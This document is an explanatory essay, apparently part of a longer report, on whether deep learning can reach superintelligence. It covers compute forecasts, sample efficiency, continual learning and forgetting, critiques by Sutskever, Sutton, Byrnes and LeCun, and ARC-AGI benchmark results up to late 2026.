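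The evolutionary figure is $10^{17}$ times larger than the figure for one lifetime. Neither is a good guide by itself, because the lifetime figure leaves out everything that evolution had already built into the brain, and the evolutionary figure includes a vast number of worms whose lives contributed nothing to human intelligence. Cotra put only 5% of her weight on the lifetime anchor and 10% on evolution. Most of the rest went to estimates in between, based on how much training a network of roughly the brain's size might need. Her median date was around 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the central estimates for AGI from compute-based models and prediction markets now fall in the 2030s, and recommends that independent researchers test these models as severely as they test climate models.

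Grok 4's training run used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 500 times Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, and it didn't produce a superintelligence. So current methods can't build one with only as much computation as a child's brain uses. Cotra herself allowed for machine learning being less efficient than the brain. A better learning method might still need only that much.

The evolutionary anchor is still about $2 \times 10^{14}$ times larger than Grok 4's run. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak, the anchor's $10^{41}$ operations would cost about a billion times the world's annual output. If spending stayed level and chips improved by 49% a year, it would take about 83 years for such a run to become as affordable as Grok 4's. If algorithms also became three times more efficient every year, it would take about 22 years. Meeting even the highest of Cotra's estimates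 with deep learning within a lifetime therefore depends mostly on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms for decades.

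## Learning from few examples and from continuing experience

The gap between frontier models and people is even wider in data than in computation, and some critics take this as a sign that deep learning systems learn in the wrong way. They say the models have poor *sample efficiency*, meaning they need too many examples to learn anything, and lack *continual learning*, because they stop learning when training ends. Both abilities could matter a great deal to a system that has to outperform a whole research field, since a new field has few examples and no textbook.

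### A child's words and a model's tokens

*AI Learning Efficiency*, a web page from Wellesley College, contrasts language models with a four-month-old baby, who will learn to talk without needing huge amounts of text from sites like Wikipedia. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023 to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words, since a token is about three quarters of an English word. That is at least 150,000 times as many words as a child hears by 13.

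But the model also learned far more subjects. A 13-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows little biochemistry or tax law, while a frontier model can discuss both in dozens of languages. Much of its training text goes toward this breadth. In the first BabyLM competition, the best entries trained on 100 million words or fewer, going over the same text many times, and scored higher on the competition's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. So a neural network can learn a lot about how language works from roughly as many words as a child hears.

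Children also learn from their other senses. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, a figure LeCun has used, the child's eyes have delivered about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. At four bytes per token, NVIDIA's 20 trillion tokens come to $8 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, about a third less. Most of what a child sees is repetitive, though, and children born blind still learn to talk, so vision can't explain most of the gap in language.

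Evolution is harder to dismiss as an explanation for how people learn from few examples. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes of data. That is much too little to store what a person knows, but it could easily hold a good learning method and some useful preferences about what to learn.

### Sutskever and the "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this the most fundamental problem. He accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, because their ancestors depended on both for hundreds of millions of years. But those ancestors didn't write software, so if people also learn mathematics and programming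 quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general way of learning, not just inherited knowledge.

Sutskever thinks models resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. He compares this student with another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and whom most people would expect to have the better career. He describes a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects that companies make this worse by designing their reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the public benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than usefulness.

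The comparison is a little unfair to the first student, since the second had eighteen years of life before those 100 hours. Still, it is a good description of a system that excels on tests and then makes a mistake no competent programmer would make.

Sutskever concludes that the "age of scaling" lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that AI has returned to an "age of research". He thinks a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He adds that new ideas don't need the largest computers, since no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 of the chips available in 2017. Events since then only partly support him. Pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026, and scores on Epoch's index kept rising at the same rate, so scaling and ordinary improvements were still producing gains. But neither trend measures how many examples a model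 needs to learn something new.

Sutskever doesn't want to replace deep learning. When Patel mentioned evidence that models might struggle to learn a value function, an estimate of how well a task is going before the final result, Sutskever called this a lack of faith in deep learning. He says a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because a robust inner sense of how the drive is going provides constant feedback. He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks the difference in generalisation between people and models comes from some other principle. He has opinions about what that principle is but won't discuss them publicly, so his proposal is impossible to assess. He also accepts that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make their efficiency harder to copy.

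Sutskever imagines the first superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old that doesn't know very much but can learn any job. Such a system would have to keep learning after its release, and current models are bad at that.

### Why new learning damages old learning

Companies could in principle keep training a model on its conversations. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that retraining after every session would be too expensive, and that training on only a few recent interactions weakens a model's general abilities. This loss is an example of catastrophic forgetting, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces to experiments on neural networks in 1989.

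A network with two weights can show how training on a new example undoes earlier learning. Suppose the network multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. It has learned to output 1 when both inputs are on, using weights of 0.5 and 0.5. An engineer then trains it to output 1 when only the first input is on. The second weight has no effect on this example, so gradient descent changes only the first weight, raising it to 1. The network now gets the new example right, but it outputs 1.5 when both inputs are on. Training on both examples together would have found weights of 1 and 0, which get both right.

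The same thing happens in large networks because most weights contribute to many skills. If $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the gradients of the loss on old and new material, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the new material changes the old loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

When the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. Pretraining mostly avoids this by mixing subjects, so that each step takes many of them into account. A model that learns from experience instead gets subjects in whatever order it encounters them.

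Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two common workarounds. Developers can mix old data with the new, or they can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a block of weights $W$, the addition is the product of two much thinner blocks:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 32, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly, but a small addition can store only a limited amount, and later training can overwrite it too. Using larger models may not solve the problem either, since Transformer reports some evidence that they forget more.

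### Sutton on imitation and consequences

Rich Sutton's objection to LLMs would remain even if forgetting were solved. Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, which many people read as an argument for scaling up LLMs, but in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that LLMs start in the wrong place because they learn what a person did in some situation, when they should try things and learn from what happens. In his view, an LLM can predict what a person would say but not what the world will do, and its network doesn't change when something unexpected happens. He also argues that an LLM has no goal, because predicting a token doesn't affect anything, and that without a goal, nothing makes one reply better than another.

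Patel answered that reinforcement learning gives models a goal, and that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

Sutton's criticism applies much better to a base model than to a 2026 agent. A coding agent runs its program, gets an error message and tries again, and training rewards it when the tests pass. These are real consequences, even if they happen inside a computer. The criticism still applies in one respect, which is that the agent's weights stop changing on release. Sutton thinks this can't work because the world is too big to teach in advance. For example, a new employee has to learn what particular clients like, and no training set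 contains that.

Sutton also denies that imitation is how people learn. Babies wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown how, and squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to human intelligence. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic. No one could work out all the steps alone, so the young copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. Even if it is small, superintelligence has to be good at things like research, which squirrels don't do and which people achieved by building on what earlier people had written down.

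Patel also asked why developers couldn't start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said that nothing was wrong with this in principle, but that researchers who start with human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to people with more scalable methods. He was predicting from past cases, and he admitted that he was speculating about the researchers' psychology.

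### Byrnes on what frozen weights cannot copy

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) gives a more precise argument about frozen weights. He uses "real" continual learning to mean that a system permanently changes its weights and can keep building new concepts on old ones. An agent that starts with random weights and becomes an expert at a video game does this, but a chatbot that looks up the user's favourite colour in a database doesn't.

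Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches such an agent learn the game Breakout over a million steps and is then frozen. The transformer might imitate the finished expert well, but to imitate the learning it would have to reproduce, using only its temporary internal signals, the effects of a million weight updates on a different network. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what those updates do is to carry them out. Human experts also improve by changing their brains over many years, so he thinks a frozen model that imitates people can't imitate that improvement.

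In Byrnes's other thought experiment, developers remove linear algebra, and everything based on it, from an LLM's training text. They then put linear algebra textbooks into its input and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to do all this for each token. It can write notes, but it has to read them with the same weights on the next pass, so he thinks they will be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks.

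One commenter disagreed about the notes, arguing that if the model writes down a clear explanation of a matrix, its early layers can use that explanation on later passes, leaving the other layers free for the next idea. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit how it processes text, and to detect when one isn't helping. The theorems about written reasoning partly support this argument, since they show that text can remove the limit on sequential steps. Byrnes grants that an LLM could even simulate a computer by writing out each step, but not that doing so would make it understand what it was computing.

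Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, which would require pretraining a model from scratch on carefully filtered text. The hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from 2026 are not a substitute, because they show that models can accomplish a lot by combining concepts they learned in training, which is compatible with Byrnes's view.

The argument about imitation is also narrower than his overall position, and he warns readers not to infer from it that LLMs can't become superintelligent. He does believe they can't, and writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs won't scale to superintelligence even with multimodal data, reinforcement learning or any other addition, "not soon, not ever". But he declines to argue for this there and says he could be wrong.

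### How much current models can learn

The simplest reply to these critics is that models already learn from their context window, the text they can take into account at one time. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments. In one environment the model fixed bugs in a single Python library, and in another it measured temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory. They scored the model on each new task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without any learning, and 49.4% of the time when it could read transcripts of its earlier attempts along with the feedback.

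That is a large improvement without any change to the weights. The model made fewer unnecessary lookups because the transcripts already showed how each environment worked, but it also often stopped checking its answers. The improvement lasts only while the transcripts stay in the context window, which has limited room. Because the tasks were closely related, the experiment shows that a model can learn how a particular workplace operates, but it doesn't show that a model can learn a new science.

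External memory makes such learning last longer. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes agents that write instructions for themselves, revise them after feedback and retrieve them for later tasks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents could do most of their learning through a well-managed memory, so developers wouldn't need to keep updating the weights.

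Systems that store what they learn as text can also forget it. Chen and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash a series of changing tasks and let software rewrite its instructions or memory as it went along. Averaged over four series, the three methods they tested ended between 1.4 and 3.7 percentage points above the starting score. In one series, the model first had to ask users for missing information, and later lost marks for asking unnecessary questions. A method that rewrote the model's instructions raised its score on the first kind of task by 15.5 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain were left by the end of the second kind. A method that retrieved the most similar past experience coped better with completely different tasks, but mixed up tasks that looked alike and needed opposite behaviour.

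External memory therefore gives a model lasting information and procedures, which are often all a job requires. Byrnes and his commenter disagree about whether it can also give a model lasting concepts.

Changing the weights during use is the most direct answer to Sutton. Mirtaheri and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter for their model as it worked. Combining this training with the transcripts raised the model's success rate from 49.4% to 51.6%. The extra gain is small, but the training helped restore the checking that the model had begun to skip.

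*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one 8-billion-parameter model, which had to learn to use software tools, then answer finance questions, then answer biology questions. Rewriting the model's instructions improved its finance score by almost 40%, but it lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while pulling it towards its own previous answers, was the only method that finished at or above the original score on all three tasks. It was poor at replacing outdated facts, which reinforcement learning did best. Methods that compress the context saved computation without teaching the model much.

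Weight updates during use can thus produce lasting skill in small experiments, but these cover only three subjects or a few dozen tasks, far less than a scientist learns in a twenty-year career. There are still some reasons for optimism. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than training on other people's data, which tends to pull the model further from its original behaviour. One of Byrnes's readers also pointed to a method from Sakana AI in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA addition containing the document's content. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't think it counted as real continual learning.

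Reinforcement learning before release certainly changes the weights, and every copy of the model keeps the result. It is less clear how much of this is new skill. A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92$$

Training may just make that rare success common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that training mostly did this in the systems they studied. The trained models solved more problems when each had one attempt, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts. By contrast, in *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original failed at however often it tried.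 So longer training can add lasting skill, but only before release and only on tasks where a program can check the answers.

### Learning from experience alone

Sutton's alternative is an agent that learns from a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Rewards can be very late, since someone who starts a company may wait ten years for a payoff. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent, deals with this by learning the value $V(s)$ of each situation $s$, a prediction of the rewards still to come. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it adjusts

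$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of distant rewards. Suppose a chess player's estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 70% after capturing a piece. The rise itself acts as a reward for the moves that led to the capture, long before the game ends.

AlphaZero is the best-known success of learning from experience. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). It starts with the rules and a network of random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Before each move, a search tries out 800 continuations. At every step it follows the move with the highest value of

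$$Q(s,a) + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average result found so far after that move, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count how often the search has visited the position and tried the move, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked, and the second favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried.

AlphaZero plays whole games against itself this way and records how often the search chose each move, as proportions $\pi_a$, and the final result $z$. Training then reduces

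$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

so the network learns to predict both the winner and the search's choices. (There is also a small penalty for large weights.) A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. After about four hours on 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then a leading chess program. In a match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost six. Its predecessor AlphaGo had started by imitating human games, and Sutton regards the improvement that came with dropping them as evidence for his view.

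AlphaZero overcomes Sutton's objection to LLMs but not Sutskever's. It played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day. This much practice was possible because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, restart it at any time and always determine who won. Starting a company can't be practised millions of times in this way. AlphaZero also needed a separately trained network for each game, so its skill at one didn't carry over to another. Sutton told Patel that the aim was never to build a single agent for all games, but he also said that no current method is good at transferring what it learns. He blames this partly on gradient descent, which finds a solution to the problems it has seen without favouring one that generalises.

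*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes extending this kind of learning to the real world. Agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and their rewards would come from measured results. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate, with the user's feedback determining which measurements matter. The essay's main example of progress is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker. AlphaProof is impressive, but it is a poor example of learning without human data, because it was built around a language model that had already learned from human text.

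David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a superintelligence that discovers knowledge from its own experience and never stops learning. The evidence for this approach still comes mainly from games and formal mathematics, where it is easy to practice and to score the results reliably. If Ineffable Intelligence succeeds with deep networks like AlphaZero's, it will have replaced LLMs with another form of deep learning.

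Poor sample efficiency also matters less for a system with many copies. If an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, 1,000 copies can collect it in the same time, provided they can share what they learn. This works well for office tasks that happen millions of times a day, but doesn't help much when the only data come from one expensive particle accelerator or a patient with a rare disease.

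### A brain-like learning algorithm

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from an algorithm like the one in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes the cortex as about 100 million copies of roughly the same unit, which begin in a random state and learn almost everything from experience. The instructions for building it must fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet this design let people learn to farm, do science and build rockets. He takes this as proof that a fairly simple and much more powerful learning algorithm exists, and guesses that somebody could train a human-level version on a single gaming graphics card.

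The brain's example doesn't prove that its algorithm is simple enough to find soon, or that LLMs can't reach superintelligence by a less efficient route. Brain-like AI has also produced very few results so far. By Byrnes's own account, nobody knows how the cortex works, the dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use.

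The algorithm Byrnes expects might still turn out to be deep learning. He broadly classes the brain's learning as reinforcement learning with a model of the world, and his examples of real continual learning include AlphaZero. He expects the eventual algorithm to be ordinary code that updates weights, by gradient descent, temporal-difference learning or something else. If it trains a deep network in small steps, it belongs to the same paradigm as the LLMs he rejects, but if it uses another kind of update, it would count only under the broadest reading of "deep learning".

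An obvious objection is that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for such an algorithm without finding it. Byrnes replies that mathematicians haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a $1 million prize, and that a proof could still look simple once someone finds it. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that the algorithm can't exist, but it doesn't help us estimate when someone will discover it.

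## World models, abstraction and symbolic reasoning

Learning quickly wouldn't help a system much if what it learned misrepresented the world. Yann LeCun thinks LLMs have this problem because they learn to predict text rather than the consequences of actions. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, worries that models store skills without being able to work out new ones. Gary Marcus thinks models need explicit symbols and rules. Some evidence has supported each of these views, but developments in 2026 challenged at least two of them.

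### Predicting a summary instead of every detail

LeCun's argument starts with planning. Someone carrying a full cup across a room has to predict what will happen if they hurry or tilt the cup. Researchers could try to train a network to learn this from video by predicting the next frame, much as an LLM predicts the next token. But most details in a frame, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, are unpredictable and unimportant.

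An LLM copes with uncertainty by giving every possible token a probability. That is impossible for pictures, since even a 200-by-200 colour image has about $256^{120{,}000}$ possible versions. A network that outputs a single best guess has a different problem. Suppose a ball on top of a wall falls to the left half the time and to the right half the time. The picture with the lowest average squared error shows a faint ball on each side, which never happens. (Modern video generators avoid this by picking one possible future, but they still have to draw every leaf.)

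The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts a summary of the scene instead. An encoder $f$ turns the visible part of the scene, $x$, into a list of numbers. A second encoder does the same for the hidden or future part, $y$. A predictor $g$ then tries to get from the first list to the second, and training reduces the difference:

$$\lVert g(f_\theta(x)) - f_{\bar\theta}(y) \rVert$$

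Because the formula compares summaries and not pixels, the encoders can drop the leaves and keep the approaching car. They could also cheat by giving every scene the same summary, which would be perfectly predictable and useless. Meta's video models discourage this by never training the second encoder directly. Its parameters slowly follow those of the first,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta$$

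with $m$ just below 1.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) tested whether such summaries are good enough for planning. Its researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, together with a record of how the arms moved. To use it, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder summarises as $s_{\text{goal}}$. The software searches for the action $a$ whose predicted result is closest to the goal,

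$$a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert g(s,a) - s_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

and the robot carries it out, takes a new picture and repeats the search. Transformer reports that the robot could move objects it had never seen before. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and managed the same with a box in 65%.

That is a lot to get from 62 hours of robot video. But the tasks were short, and the researchers had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages for picking up and placing objects. AMI Labs, LeCun's new company, has raised over $1 billion to extend the approach. It hopes that a model of cause and effect could eventually plan the steps toward a goal like launching a product in a new market, as well as guide a robot's hand. Nobody knows yet whether summaries learned from video would help with that kind of planning.

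Throwing away detail is also risky, because which details matter depends on the task. A hairline crack in a bridge matters to an engineer, but it takes up very few pixels in a video and barely affects the next few seconds, so an encoder may discard it.

Video generators show why LeCun doesn't trust realistic pictures as evidence of understanding. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an AI agent can explore for a few minutes, using only simple actions such as walking and jumping. World Labs, which makes a similar system, wrote that the output of both is limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is", as quoted in Transformer.

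LLMs have trouble handling physical objects. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid. All nine got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The models that moved a box onto a shelf did so by pressing it between the robot's palms, without using the fingers.

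This fits LeCun's argument, but some of the trouble may come from the controls. In a separate experiment, Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms, and succeeded in five out of ten attempts. With the same model and better control software, it succeeded in all ten and took about a quarter as long.

### What a next-token predictor represents

An LLM only has to output tokens, but the layers in between can represent anything that helps it do so, which might include a good model of the world. *Transformer* calls the evidence mixed and describes a study on each side.

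In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data consisted of 20 million random games written as lists of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", and included neither the board nor the rules. After training, only about 0.01% of the moves the network ranked most likely were illegal.

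The researchers then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out the board from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. To check that the first network was using this information, they altered its activity so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The moves the network predicted as legal changed to match, with about 0.1 errors on average by the rules of the altered board, compared with 2.7 before the change. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output.

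Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The transformers learned to produce legal turns almost perfectly, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection.

But two routes that reach the same intersection should have the same possible continuations, and the networks often treated them differently. The map that the researchers reconstructed from a network's answers contained streets that don't exist, including some that crossed over others at impossible angles. These errors also made the networks bad at handling detours. When the researchers forced a detour about 1% of the time, the share of valid journeys from a network trained on the shortest routes fell from nearly 100%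 to about 67%.

The difference in training data helps reconcile the two studies. The Othello games were random and covered many unusual positions, while the shortest routes rarely showed what to do after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on random routes handled detours much better, and that an Othello network trained on random games had a more coherent world model than one trained on championship games. The same architecture and next-token objective can therefore produce a good or bad world model, depending on the training data.

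This suggests that an LLM trained to predict text can learn to model the world, but won't necessarily do so. We can't tell from ordinary test scores whether it has. Reinforcement learning may help, since a model that practises a task makes mistakes and encounters their consequences, which is a little like training on random routes.

LeCun has also argued in talks that LLMs are bound to be unreliable because small errors accumulate over a long answer, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task. That calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models often correct an error a few lines after making it.

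### Intelligence as efficiency

LeCun likes a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, which The Decoder quotes: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Chollet tried to make a similar idea measurable.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to judging intelligence by skill at a task. Developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or hand-written knowledge, so a high score may show only how much they spent. He defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some weighting, his formula for a range of tasks is

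$$\text{intelligence} \propto \text{average of}\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it has encountered since. Two systems with equal skill can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times more experience to reach that skill.

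Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles with coloured grids. A solver might see three pairs of grids in which the largest shape in the first grid turns red in the second, and then have to apply the same rule to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas that young children have, such as that objects persist and one thing can be inside another. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorising answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. Its designers also designed the puzzles so that a solver would find it harder to succeed by trying huge numbers of simple programs (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

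ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. The score for each level depends on $h$, the number of actions a fairly good human needed on a first attempt, and $a$, the number the AI needed:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

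An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Extra credit for beating the human is limited. Later levels count for more, so an AI that completes only the first three levels of a five-level game can get at most 40%.

People "can solve 100%" of the games in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished all its levels. The foundation kept only games that met this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

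### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The scores rose much faster than the tests' designers expected.

| Test | Typical task | Early score | Score in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | A grid puzzle that takes a person about 30 seconds | About 20% (2020) | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | A grid puzzle that takes a person about 5 minutes | About 3% (May 2025) | 90.4% verified by ARC Prize; 95% according to OpenAI |
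| ARC-AGI-3 | A game with unknown rules and an unknown goal | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% with the standard software; 99.9% with OpenAI's |

The 20% on ARC-AGI-1 came from a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that LLMs that answer without reasoning first still do badly on that test. Progress came from letting the system adapt to each puzzle. In a 2024 competition, the best entries reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the puzzle's own examples. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, did better by writing out their reasoning.

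Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in the same way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that a network with only 4 billion parameters won the 2025 competition with 24%, at $0.20 a puzzle. According to a post copied on the Longterm Wiki, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% late that year at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system that repeatedly refined Gemini's answers scored 54% at $30 a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

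When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best model scored 0.5%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a score he called both scandalously bad and scandalously good. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day.

The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI found that the earlier standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, Sol's score on the public games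 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted settings like these as fair, provided they weren't designed for the test and all customers can use them. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both kinds of harness. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness, even at the setting with no extra reasoning.

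TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. A newer model has almost no room to improve on 99.9%, and for November's release, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* lists benchmarks in office work, law and coding.

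### Whether the scores answer Chollet

The simplest defence of Chollet's objection would be that the models had trained on similar puzzles. ARC puzzles are easy to generate and check, so a developer could train a model on millions of them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether deliberately or not. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on grids of numbers, the model mentioned the right colour for each number in its reasoning, though nobody had named the test or told it which colour each number stood for.

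The same suspicion applies to Opus 5, which made the first big jump on ARC-AGI-3, because Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of one familiar kind of game before making a move, but scored below its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect this pattern if Opus 5 had been trained on similar games, but the results don't show whether it was.

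Practice seems less likely to explain all of Astra's result. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones and checked that the same program couldn't easily solve two of them. In an earlier experiment, a harness written for a few public games took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, so knowing tricks for some games doesn't help much with the rest. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

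Cost is a better objection, at least for now. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 a game, plus a bonus for finishing. If the cost of running the same AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the AI would cost about the same as the testers in about two and a half years.

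More seriously, ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gets inside the game. Chollet's formula also counts everything that came before, and a frontier model has read trillions of tokens and probably practised on a great many games. By the full formula, Astra could be much less intelligent than the people it beat. The result doesn't resolve the complaints about how much data models need, but it shows that a model with this much training can form a new abstraction from a few dozen actions, which many people doubted.

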